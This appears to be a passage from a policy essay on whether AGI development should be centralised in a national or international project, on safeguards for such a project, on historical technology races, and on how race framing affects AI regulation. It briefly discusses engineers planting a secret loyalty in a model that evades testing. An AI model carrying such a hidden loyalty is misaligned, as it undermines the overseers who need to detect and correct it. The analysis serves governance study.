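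Merging AI companies into one project could make their AI either harder or easier to steal. If three companies with 2,000 staff each merged, spies would face one security system instead of three, and the government could spend more on it. But if the project grew to 10,000 staff, spies would have more people to bribe than at the three companies combined. The project would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might be stronger and come earlier. Forethought therefore thinks a merger is more likely to keep AI from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and a strong reason to try harder.

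Forethought's main worry about a single project is that it would concentrate power. No other Western developer would have a comparable system. The public would probably get worse access to advanced AI, because the project would not need to sell its best models to keep up with a competitor. The project would also be closer to the government, because one president can control one project much more tightly than five.

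Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, but it stresses that it could easily be wrong. The guess depends partly on its estimate that the chance of disaster from misaligned AI is below 10%. Suppose a merger cut that chance by a fifth but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 6%, and that both outcomes were equally bad. The merger would add 4 percentage points of dictatorship risk, while removing 1 point of misalignment risk if that risk started at 5%, or 10 points if it started at 50%. But even a very high estimate of misalignment risk supports a merger only if the merger would reduce that risk, and Barnett and Scher, who fear extinction, doubt that a national project would.

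Some supporters reply that a single project is inevitable, so it would be better to set up a good one early. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI cost $100 billion to build and earned $300 billion, two companies could each build it, split the revenue and still make a profit. The leading company also doesn't have to pull away from the rest. Forethought suggests that a government could make it offer cheap access to models close to its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. Selling weights would keep rivals in business, but it would also give thieves more places to steal them from.

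### Safety features for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with experts to propose seven safeguards that a single US government AGI project would need. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development. She does not estimate how well each safeguard would hold up under pressure to win a race, but the most time-consuming ones would probably be dropped first.

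| Feature | Failure it addresses | Likely fate in a race |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules and channels for dissent | Leaders hear of a danger too late, or staff are afraid to mention it | Reports would continue, but staff might stop dissenting |
| Pause rules | Training continues after a warning sign | Weak, because every pause costs time |
| Board with binding powers | People in a hurry judge the safety of their own work | Strong on paper if Congress creates it, but open to political pressure |
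| Internal audit and a separate risk team | Safety measures look effective but are not | Likely to stay, though leaders could ignore the findings |
| Office for intelligence and crisis planning | Developers exaggerate a rival's progress, or have no plan for a crisis | Likely to stay, but might lose its independence |
| Project to develop treaty verification | Rivals want an agreement but cannot check it | Could last, because it sits outside the main project |
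| Plan for automated research | AI does research faster than people can review it | Weak, because its limits directly slow progress |

Reporting to the project's leaders takes little effort. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever effective computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, which carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

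Her pause rules are much more demanding. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, but longer halts would need approval from progressively more senior people. This carries some risk of sabotage, though a saboteur could not delay the work for long without their support. The project would also have to stop at fixed checkpoints, such as before training a model, using it internally, or giving it new permissions. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe enough. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

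Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single project could keep such rules more easily than competing companies could, since no domestic rival could take advantage of its caution. But it would still have foreign rivals, and she accepts that fear of being overtaken might lead it to tolerate some risk of catastrophe.

Another obstacle is scientific, because nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a project following her rules would probably have to pause, and that the rules would in effect delay AGI until the science improved. A government that mainly wanted safe AGI could accept that delay, but a programme founded to beat China could keep the rules only if its leaders were prepared to stop racing, and people who chose to lead such a programme would be unlikely to want that.

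Her plan for automated research creates a similar conflict. If AI systems made research 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. She therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up, even though speed is the main reason to automate the research.

The board would be the most important safeguard, because it could refuse permission for a large training run. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give it that power by law and to fill it with civilian experts on AI risk. One model is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. Its five members need Senate approval, and no more than three can belong to the same party. Another model is the commission that regulates nuclear power, whose decisions are binding. But a law cannot guarantee that the board would stay independent. In 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the nuclear power commission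 and the inspectors general of more than a dozen federal agencies. A future president could try to dismiss members of an AGI board that refused to let the project continue.

### Who could misuse a single project

The president could order a single project to monitor political opponents or to run security forces that never refused an order. The project's leaders could hide its best model from the president and use it for themselves. A few engineers could give a model a secret loyalty to themselves that did not show up in tests. All of this is possible in a private company, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a handful of companies already hold a great deal of power over AI. But a company that tried to seize power would face a government and rivals with similar technology. A single national project would leave fewer outside experts able to discover a secret loyalty and fewer independent organisations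 able to resist.

Courts are a real check, but they are slow, and someone using AI to seize power might need only days. Judge Lin ruled against the government about six months after Hegseth's ultimatum. In early September a senior Pentagon official declared that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026), and the designation under the second law remained in place. The litigation was still not over by late November.

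A court case also needs someone willing and able to bring it. Anthropic was an independent company that could pay for lawyers, while an employee of a secret state project would be in a much weaker position. Current law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse supports a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

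Congress could use the project's budget to control it, and could demand regular reports. Congress would have less influence if the project could support itself by selling AI. Forethought suggests limiting the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians. Secrecy would be a harder problem to solve, since only a few members of Congress might be allowed to see the most important reports.

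Control of the project could also be split. The project might do only the basic training and safety tests, while private companies adapted slightly weaker models and sold them to the public, so that outsiders always had AI close to the project's best. Forethought warns that officials can reverse such a policy more easily than a company can ignore its competitors, and asks what would make a project obey any check once it had enormous power. A split would therefore work best if it began early, before the project had a system that could overpower everyone else.

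The project could also publish rules for its model, such as a ban on helping to rig an election or attack civilians, and let outside experts test whether the model followed them. Such rules could partly replace the check that soldiers provide when they refuse a dictator's orders. But Anthropic's published restrictions were a reason for blacklisting it, and the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. Rules made by Congress would have a stronger legal basis, because they could make those tasks unlawful. Even with published rules, independent experts would need access to the model itself to detect a secret loyalty.

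The dispute also shows that competition between developers is only a partial check. Having several projects can protect a developer's right to refuse a use without preventing that use. As an independent company, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and keep its other customers, but the Pentagon could look for a competitor willing to accept those terms.

### A joint international project

Several governments could also divide power over AGI by building it together. Supporters often call for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that its member states pay for jointly. Some use the name for a plan in which governments would share computing power and publish research while companies carried on as before. Others mean a joint project that would be the only one allowed to build the most advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed such a monopoly in 2023, called the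 Multinational AGI Consortium, with a ban on similar work everywhere else.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether governments should develop AGI together and what the best joint project would look like. One note, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a plain-English draft of a treaty. Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress that it does not plan to continue.

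The main attraction of a joint international project is that no single president or party would control the result. Members would also have less reason to attack a project they had a share in. They could split the encryption key to the model's weights among five governments, so that nobody could use the model unless at least three agreed. That would stop one government from acting alone, but three allied governments could still use the model without the other two.

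Membership is the hardest problem for a joint project. If China stayed out, it would see the project as a larger American one, and the race would continue. If China joined, the United States would be sharing its most valuable technology with the country it most fears. American leaders might accept that if they thought racing was more dangerous than losing their lead. The members would then have to agree on voting rules. If every member had a veto, the project might never decide anything, and if the United States had a majority of the votes, the others would have little reason to trust it.

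CERN publishes its results, but a joint AGI project would have to keep its weights and methods secret. This would be difficult because it would employ people from many countries, some of whom might be spying for their governments. On the other hand, scientists from rival states would watch one another closely, so a secret loyalty might be harder to hide than in a national project.

International laboratories are also slow. CERN's member states approved its largest particle accelerator in 1994, and it first ran in 2008. If AGI is a few years away, an open laboratory on that timetable would build it long after companies did. A laboratory with a monopoly could be slow because rival projects would be banned, but enforcing the ban would require strict inspections. Member states would also need to prevent the host country from seizing the building and its computers, perhaps by spreading the data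 centres across several countries.

Barnett and Scher would rather have governments build an "off switch", the shared ability to monitor dangerous AI development and stop it if they choose. Governments could do this without sharing a model or agreeing on who should control it. Barnett and Scher think an international halt is less likely than a national project to end in loss of control or war, but they still see a moderate risk that a halt would lock in a bad political order.

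Rival governments could start with something smaller, such as the joint work on verifying AI agreements that Hastings-Woodhouse suggests. This would not require either side to show the other its best model. The United States and the Soviet Union did similar work in 1988, when they tested ways to monitor each other's underground nuclear explosions while still competing in nuclear weapons.

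## The Manhattan Project comparison and earlier technology races

People who argue about a national AGI programme cite the Manhattan Project more often than any other historical example. In 1942 the US government began a secret, army-run effort to build an atomic bomb. Factories in Tennessee and Washington State produced the uranium and plutonium, and scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapon. They tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japanese cities the next month.

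Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that analysts have compared AI to at least fifty things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but that the nuclear comparison is now everywhere. The US Energy Secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission made the same comparison. Supporters usually mean that the government should unite public and private talent behind one urgent aim, as CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* explains. The comparison also suggests that an AGI project would succeed as the original did, but this is justified only if AGI resembles the bomb in the ways that made the Manhattan Project work.

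### A known goal and a clear test

By 1942 physicists understood that enough of the right kind of uranium or plutonium, packed tightly enough, should explode. They still had to make the material and find a way to pack it. Martin and Halina argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the project succeeded because half a century of physics had already supplied the principles. A crash programme is a much riskier investment when the principles are unknown. The National Interest (2025) similarly attributes the success to decades of open, government-funded science that America shared with its closest allies.

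Martin and Halina wrote before ChatGPT, and their objection has become weaker. Developers still have no agreed theory of intelligence, but they have found that models improve fairly steadily with more computing power, so Aschenbrenner can treat AGI as largely an engineering problem. However, physicists could estimate how much uranium a bomb needed, while nobody can calculate how much computing power AGI needs. Even with the physics mostly settled, the Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times an early estimate of about $148 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009).

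The bomb also had a clear test of success. After the explosion in the New Mexico desert, everyone on the project knew it had worked. No single experiment could show whether a machine was AGI, because people disagree about the definition and models have uneven abilities. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, while AI becomes more valuable by degrees.

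This contrast is slightly overstated. Nuclear strength also comes in degrees, since one crude bomb is worth much less than an arsenal that can survive an attack. And if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, reaching it would matter at least as much as getting the first bomb. But the comparison fits only if superintelligence would be decisive, so supporters of a race can't use the comparison to prove that it would be.

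### Who started it, who paid and who bought it

Refugee scientists had to persuade the US government to take nuclear weapons seriously, but the state then owned the Manhattan Project, ran it and was its only customer. Private companies started frontier AI, own the models and sell them worldwide. According to an article in the South China Morning Post, the American state has gone from owner to "mere tenant". This slightly exaggerates the change, because companies such as DuPont did much of the work in the 1940s too. But DuPont had no existing nuclear weapons business to protect. Adam Tooze, an economic historian, notes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks, people immediately suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their own businesses.

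Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is useful as a warning about concentrating power in one person. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to their use. Her example gives little support to a national AGI programme under presidential control, since that would move the decision from one person to another.

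Cost has changed most. Martin and Halina wrote that no AI project was yet close to the cost of the Manhattan Project, which peaked at 0.4% of GDP. By 2026, four technology companies were planning to invest about six times that share in one year, though not all of it in AI. The state had to pay for the bomb because nobody else would, but companies are already funding AI, so the comparison is now a weak argument for public money.

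The last feature is that the government was the only customer for the bomb. The Congressional Research Service warned of this when some politicians wanted a Manhattan Project for energy in the 2000s. New energy technology has to appeal to private buyers, and it has to be cheap and clean as well as effective. The United States spent $118 billion on energy research between 1974 and 2008, more than five times the cost of the Manhattan Project after inflation, and most people consider the results less successful. AGI falls somewhere between the bomb and energy technology, because an army could use it without anyone else buying it, but most of the promised economic benefits would depend on millions of firms and households adopting it.

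### Secrecy

Wellerstein (2013) explains in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that much of the project's secrecy was mainly meant to stop Germany from learning about the bomb. The secrecy also kept Americans uninformed. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department almost unlimited money for a project they knew very little about. A secret AGI programme could escape oversight in the same way.

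Soviet spies infiltrated Los Alamos despite its security. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that even with security as good as Los Alamos had, the key ideas behind advanced AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind. That would leave little time for safety work just before the most dangerous systems arrived.

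A theft of AI weights could reduce the leader's advantage more than the theft of bomb designs did. The Soviet Union did not test its own bomb until August 1949, four years after the United States, which is twice the lead Aschenbrenner hopes for. Besides the designs, it needed uranium and plutonium, which it had to produce itself because spies could not send home useful amounts. China already has some advanced chips and could run a stolen model on them straight away.

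### What an imperfect comparison is good for

Critics in Hatz's review also object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is software and therefore hard to detect, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the nuclear comparison can still be useful. It provides a vocabulary for discussing strategy, shows which policies have failed, and makes ambitious proposals seem less absurd because governments once seriously considered similar ones.

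In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan at the United Nations. Under the plan, an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities, and America would then give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused. Hatz cites research by Boudreaux and colleagues concluding that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only later, when each could destroy the other.

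This history counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to race ahead and then offer China a generous deal. The Soviet Union rejected the offer the United States made while it had a nuclear monopoly, and cooperated once neither side could dominate. This is only one case, and Stalin might have rejected any plan, but the failed offer is still relevant to anyone who cites the Manhattan Project as a model.

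### How the race with Germany looked afterwards

Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the year before. In April 1939 the German government started a uranium research programme and banned uranium exports (Quinn, 2014, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). When an Allied raid later damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material used in reactors, German engineers soon repaired it, according to HistoryNet. Many people in the Manhattan Project thought Germany might be two years ahead.

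Germany decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in 1942. Its officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. German research continued on a small scale. In December of the same year, President Roosevelt gave final approval to build the American bomb.

The project's secrecy made this harder to discover. Its leaders told military intelligence nothing about atomic energy, so intelligence officers did not know what to look for in Germany. In late 1943 the army therefore created a unit of scientists and soldiers. The unit followed the Allied armies through Italy, France and Germany to question physicists and collect documents (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Alsos Mission*, 2014).

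In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, papers the unit found in Strasbourg convinced its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even in reactor research. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remained worried about roughly 1,200 tons of uranium ore that the German army had seized in Belgium. He did not report that the danger seemed to be over until his men found most of the ore in April 1945, weeks before Germany surrendered.

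By then American officials had other reasons to continue. The United States was still fighting Japan, and a weapon that had cost around $2 billion was almost ready. Officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union, and in March 1945 American bombers destroyed a uranium plant near Berlin because Soviet troops would reach it first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition to restrict the bomb's use against Japan, but it failed. Martin and Halina think AI resembles the Manhattan Project only in that the people who build a powerful technology may have little say in how others use it.

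The decision to start the project may still have been right, because even a small chance of Hitler getting the bomb first would have justified a large effort in 1942. This argument is less convincing for AGI if the programme itself could cause a catastrophe, since it might then be as dangerous as the threat it was meant to guard against. The decision to continue the project after Strasbourg is more worrying. A government that started an AGI programme out of fear of China might also find reasons to continue after learning that China was not racing.

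American intelligence also made the opposite mistake, underestimating the Soviet programme. Houghton, a historian of nuclear intelligence, writes that the Soviet Union got the bomb almost four years earlier than American national security experts had expected.

### The Apollo alternative

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) call for a large American programme modelled on Apollo rather than the Manhattan Project. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first permanent AI chief. They argue that a secret military AGI programme would make the public suspicious of AI, much as the bomb made people suspicious of nuclear power. They also argue that it might push China into a contest to build power stations and data centres, which China is good at.

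Chessen and Martell's alternative would be public and under civilian control. It would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, and pay for applications in education and health care. It would also fund research that companies neglect, including safety, security and different technical routes to AGI. The government would build up national data and electricity supplies, and diplomats would try to keep the rivalry with China from escalating. They draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country gains technological power mainly by spreading inventions through its economy, not by making them first.

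This would change who benefits from public spending and how much outsiders could see. But Chessen and Martell leave the hardest decisions about AGI open: whether the state or companies would train the most capable models, what would count as success, and who could stop the work if a model proved dangerous. Openness is also risky if AGI could be misused. They answer that attempts to restrict the knowledge would probably fail, which is plausible for general methods but doesn't apply to the weights of a particular model.

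Apollo also resembles their programme less than they suggest. Like the Manhattan Project, Apollo had one clear goal and one customer, the government. Their programme has seven objectives, many of which depend on private adoption, so it looks more like the energy research of the 1970s. It might still be a good use of money, but Apollo's success is not strong evidence that it would work.

Apollo was also part of a race. Congress funded it in 1961 after the Soviet Union put the first human in space, and the Soviet government later began a secret programme to land a cosmonaut on the Moon. Soviet officials denied for years that they had competed, and the details came out only in the late 1980s. China might therefore see even an open, civilian AGI programme as a challenge, and a rival may be racing even when there is no public evidence of it.

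### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A month later the Gaither Report, written by a committee advising President Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling behind in missiles. American planners feared that the Soviet Union could soon destroy most of their bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate.

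Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, later described the secret predictions of Soviet missile numbers he saw in 1958. The US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps by 1959, and thousands later in the decade. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

Spy satellites showed that there was no such gap. In September 1961 the official intelligence estimate was only 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. Ellsberg put the number of operational Soviet missiles at four, all at one site, compared with about 40 American missiles.

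The analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union would build as many missiles as it could. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages", although he had decided against a crash programme. The Air Force, which made some of the highest estimates, also had an interest in them because it wanted more missiles.

The American build-up continued after the correction, and by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 land-based long-range missiles. The Soviet Union began its own large build-up in the 1960s, perhaps partly in response. If so, a false belief in a race helped to start a real one. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to want more missiles, including their humiliation in the Cuban crisis of 1962.

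### Japan's Fifth Generation and the programmes that answered it

The earlier technology race closest to the one over AGI began in 1982, when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. The ten-year project aimed to build computers that could reason with large stores of knowledge and understand human language. Its engineers planned to use many processors working at once and logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stated facts and rules. Many Americans took the plan seriously because Japanese companies were already overtaking American ones in memory chips. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could come to dominate computing.

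The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. The initiative spent about $1 billion over ten years, according to *Strategic Computing*, a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman. Its main goal was machine intelligence, with three military demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Britain's Alvey Programme, also from 1983, had about £350 million over five years, including £200 million from the government. It covered chip design, software engineering, knowledge-based systems, and ways for people to communicate with computers.

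Japan's project ended without producing the intelligent machines its planners had promised. It spent more than ¥50 billion, or roughly $300 million to $400 million, and produced parallel computers that ran logic programs quickly. But few customers wanted them, because ordinary computers had become cheaper and faster. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software to anyone for free.

The American and British programmes missed their larger aims too. DARPA's vehicle could follow roads slowly under good conditions, but the agency abandoned that version in the late 1980s and remained far from achieving machine intelligence. Alvey brought companies and universities together and produced useful research, but the official evaluation found little improvement in British industry's competitiveness.

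Western governments had judged Japan's ambitions correctly but overestimated the method it had chosen. Like Japan's own planners, they also wrongly expected that enough money would produce machine intelligence within a decade. This supports Martin and Halina's point that a crash programme is risky when nobody knows the principles. It also shows the danger of copying a rival's goal without knowing whether anyone can reach it.

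### What the cases can show

| Case | What American officials feared | What the rival was doing | Did the American programme reach its goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1939–45 | A lead of up to two years | Small-scale research after 1942 | Yes |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Hundreds of missiles by 1960 or 1961 | Deploying a handful | Yes, though there was no gap to close |
| Moon race, 1961–69 | Soviet dominance in space | Trying to land a cosmonaut, in secret | Yes |
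| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Japanese dominance in computing | Building machines that few people wanted | No |

Officials overestimated the danger from the rival in three of the four cases. That is a good reason to pay to find out what a rival is doing before trying to get ahead of it. Spy satellites corrected the missile estimates and cost far less than a thousand missiles.

A programme's success depended little on whether its founders were right about the rival. The Manhattan Project built a bomb even though Germany had dropped out of the race, and Strategic Computing failed to produce machine intelligence even though Japan was trying to build it. Having a clear engineering problem to solve seems to have mattered more. If AGI has become such a problem, a large programme might succeed whatever China does, but money alone will not be enough if AGI still depends on missing ideas.

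All four efforts had useful by-products. The Manhattan Project led to nuclear power and the national laboratories that now run much of the Genesis Mission. The alarm over Sputnik led Congress to create NASA and to spend more on science education, and Apollo's scholarships helped train a generation of engineers. Strategic Computing supported parallel computers, early research on self-driving vehicles, and work that led to a planning tool the US military used to move equipment in the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA officials claimed that this tool alone repaid the agency's entire investment in AI, but they had an obvious interest in saying so. By-products are a weak argument for racing, because a government could have paid for many of them directly.

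A few cases cannot show whether the United States should race for AGI. Other threats were exaggerated too. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers when there were only about 30. The Soviet Union built an enormous biological weapons programme partly because it assumed the United States would cheat on a 1972 treaty, although President Nixon had already ended the American programme. With the German bomb, the missiles and the Fifth Generation, that makes five overestimates, against one underestimate of the first Soviet bomb. But if overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, at least five of six errors would be overestimates about 11% of the time.

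These examples are also not a random sample, because critics of racing collect false alarms, and threats that officials judged correctly are less memorable. No one can know what would have happened if the United States had held back. If Germany had decided in 1943 to build a bomb after all, and there had been no Manhattan Project, people might now cite the bomb as the classic case of a government that did too little. Another important difference from AGI is that no one feared a missile or a Moon rocket would start pursuing goals of its own.

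## How race framing changes a policy argument

In the late 1950s, American politicians called the supposed Soviet lead in missiles a "missile gap", which suggested that the United States should close it. The word "race" has a similar effect on arguments about AI. Anyone who accepts the word has already partly accepted that their country should go faster, before considering any particular policy.

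### Framing and securitisation

Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its features stand out and others fade, even if the facts stay the same. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two ways of fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described the first programme as saving 200 people, 72% of the students chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same outcome as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it. People tend to gamble more when they are thinking about losses. Race framing describes slower AI development as a loss, so it may make risky policies more attractive, though a puzzle about a disease is only indirect evidence of this.

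Securitisation happens when a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience accepts this as grounds for exceptional measures. The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in the 1990s. The threat may be real, as it was when Britain rationed food in 1940 while German submarines were sinking its supply ships. But people who think survival is at stake stop weighing a measure against ordinary goods such as privacy or fair competition. New America's *The Rise of Techno-Nationalism* criticises a school of thought that would let national security override every other interest in technology policy.

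Two phone makers can race to sell the first folding screen without anyone fearing for the country. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) argues that American officials and companies have made the AI race a matter of national survival by equating leadership in AI with national security. A policy choice with several reasonable answers then becomes a yes-or-no question about the nation's future.

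### How delay comes to look like defeat

A race on a track has one finish line, one prize and a clock. If AI development is like that, any delay helps the rival, including a delay caused by a safety rule.

Suppose a law required three months of independent testing before a developer could release a powerful model. In ordinary economic competition, the law would cost the developer three months of sales, which legislators could weigh against the accidents testing would prevent. In a race, it would also take three months off the country's lead. That would halve a six-month lead, but would put the rival ahead if the lead were only two months. The danger the law is meant to reduce is the same in every case. Nobody knows exactly how long the lead is, so an opponent of the law can always suggest that the lead is too short.

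Thinking only about delay also hides differences between rules. A company can test one model while it trains the next, so a testing law may delay sales more than research. A rule on labelling AI-generated videos takes hardly any time from the people trying to build AGI. A rule that makes developers guard their model weights could even lengthen the lead, because it slows down anyone trying to steal them.

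It is also easy to forget that the rival regulates its own developers. Since 2023 Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to file details of their algorithms and pass security assessments. Abiri notes that Beijing dropped a stricter plan for blanket licensing, apparently to help the industry.

In a 2018 conference paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early account of the harm that talk of an AI race could do by itself, separate from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning one. Working out how to use AI well requires slow discussion among many groups, and race rhetoric makes such discussion look like a luxury. It may also persuade people to leave the decisions to whoever seems to be ahead.

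Pascal and Hwang (2019) objected to the rhetoric when the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said the United States might be losing an AI arms race to China. They agreed that China's strengths were a serious concern, but thought a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better.

### The argument against regulation

The best-known policy argument based on the race has three premises and a conclusion:

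1. Regulation slows down American developers.
2. If they slow down, the United States will lose the race.
3. Losing the race would be catastrophic.
4. Therefore, the United States should not regulate AI.

Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He asks whether deregulation would bring the security its supporters promise, not whether there is a race.

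Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the argument leaves out the harm the rules would prevent. Suppose a testing law raised the chance of losing the race from 20% to 22% and cut the chance of an equally bad AI disaster from 10% to 6%. The law would be worth having even though it slowed developers and losing would be catastrophic. Someone who opposes a rule on these grounds therefore needs to say roughly how much it would slow developers and what harm it would prevent.

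The best defence of the argument is about timing. A country's laws bind only the developers within its reach. If strict rules meant that the most powerful AI was built abroad, American legislators would be regulating the second-best systems while a rival decided how to use the best ones. On this view, it would be better to build the most powerful AI first and regulate afterwards. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made a similar argument when he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard, as Transformer reported.

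This defence makes safety a reason to race, but it still depends on the three premises. It also assumes that the winner would go on to regulate. Companies that had just won the race would be richer and more influential than they are today, so they might be harder to regulate.

### Whether rules slow developers down

Abiri thinks that well-designed rules often help companies, because clear rules let them plan, while uncertainty about who is liable for harm can stop them from acting. His evidence comes largely from environmental law. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner inventions. He even credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD.

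The comparison with cars only partly supports him. Emissions standards helped makers of electric cars by penalising petrol cars, which created demand for the alternative. A law that requires tests for rare disasters does much less to attract customers. A small average effect across many industries could also hide a large effect on the few companies at the frontier of AI.

Some complaints about regulation are reasonable, such as OpenAI's objection to a patchwork of state laws. Fifty different sets of reporting duties would cost more than one set, without a proportionate gain in safety. But this is a reason for a single federal law. It supports having no law only if Congress overrides the state laws without replacing them.

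The first premise is therefore true of only some rules, and a general statement about "regulation" does not show whether a particular bill is one of them.

### Whether slowing down loses the race

According to Abiri, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting protections for a lead that disappears within months.

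The figure probably overstates how close the two countries are. Scores bunch together when every model nears full marks on a test, and Chinese models were still months behind in 2026 on a broader index. A supporter of racing could also use a small gap to argue for moving faster, since a short delay would erase a small lead.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether anyone can win the race for good. A lead of a few months is worth little if others keep catching up, but it could be decisive once AI systems take over AI research. Others have caught up quickly in recent years, but that does not rule out a decisive lead later, because AI systems had not yet taken over the research. Dario Amodei has argued that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage" (quoted in Amadori et al.).

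They also quote a pitch in which his company, Anthropic, told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds of development. So far this looks doubtful, because the Chinese company Zhipu matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview at one important hacking task about five months later. But the forecast was mainly about the years after 2026, so it could still come true.

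The second premise therefore holds only if there is a point beyond which the leader can't be caught, and if the rule in question would change who gets there first. A year-long ban on large training runs might change that, but a law about chatbots for children is very unlikely to.

### Whether losing would be catastrophic

The best support for the third premise is the dominance doctrine, the view that superintelligence would be decisive, along with Aschenbrenner's fear of a dictatorship that could never lose power. James Fearon doubts that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, but someone who doesn't share those doubts has good reason to fear coming second.

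Abiri answers that deregulation would bring its own dangers over three periods. In the near term he expects cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, then AI that helps small groups make biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. He takes this timetable from Amodei's 2023 testimony to the US Senate. A lead over China would not protect Americans from most of these dangers, because the technology spreads. If each country drops its safeguards out of fear of the other, both become less safe, which is what he means by mutually assured deregulation.

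He sometimes claims too much, as when he writes that deregulation guarantees that countries will deploy AGI they cannot control. The evidence supports only a serious and disputed risk of this. Some of the rules he favours would also do little against a hostile state. For example, requiring American companies to label AI-generated images would not stop a foreign intelligence service from producing unlabelled ones.

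A more basic problem with the argument is that "losing" means different things in the second and third premises. The second is most plausible if losing means that a Chinese company releases a better model or wins more customers, since heavy regulation could well cause that. The third is most plausible if losing means that a hostile state alone has superintelligence. A country that lost in David Sacks's sense, with the world running on its rival's technology, would be poorer and less influential, but its survival would not be in doubt. The argument works only if losing means the same thing throughout. If it means the catastrophic kind, supporters have to show that ordinary safety rules would determine who gets superintelligence.

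### One race, several conclusions

Deregulation is only one of the policies that people have defended by pointing to the race. In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and the leading companies sent in their requests. The quotations that Abiri collects from four of them show how differently they used the same theme:

| Company | What it wrote about competition or security | What it asked for |
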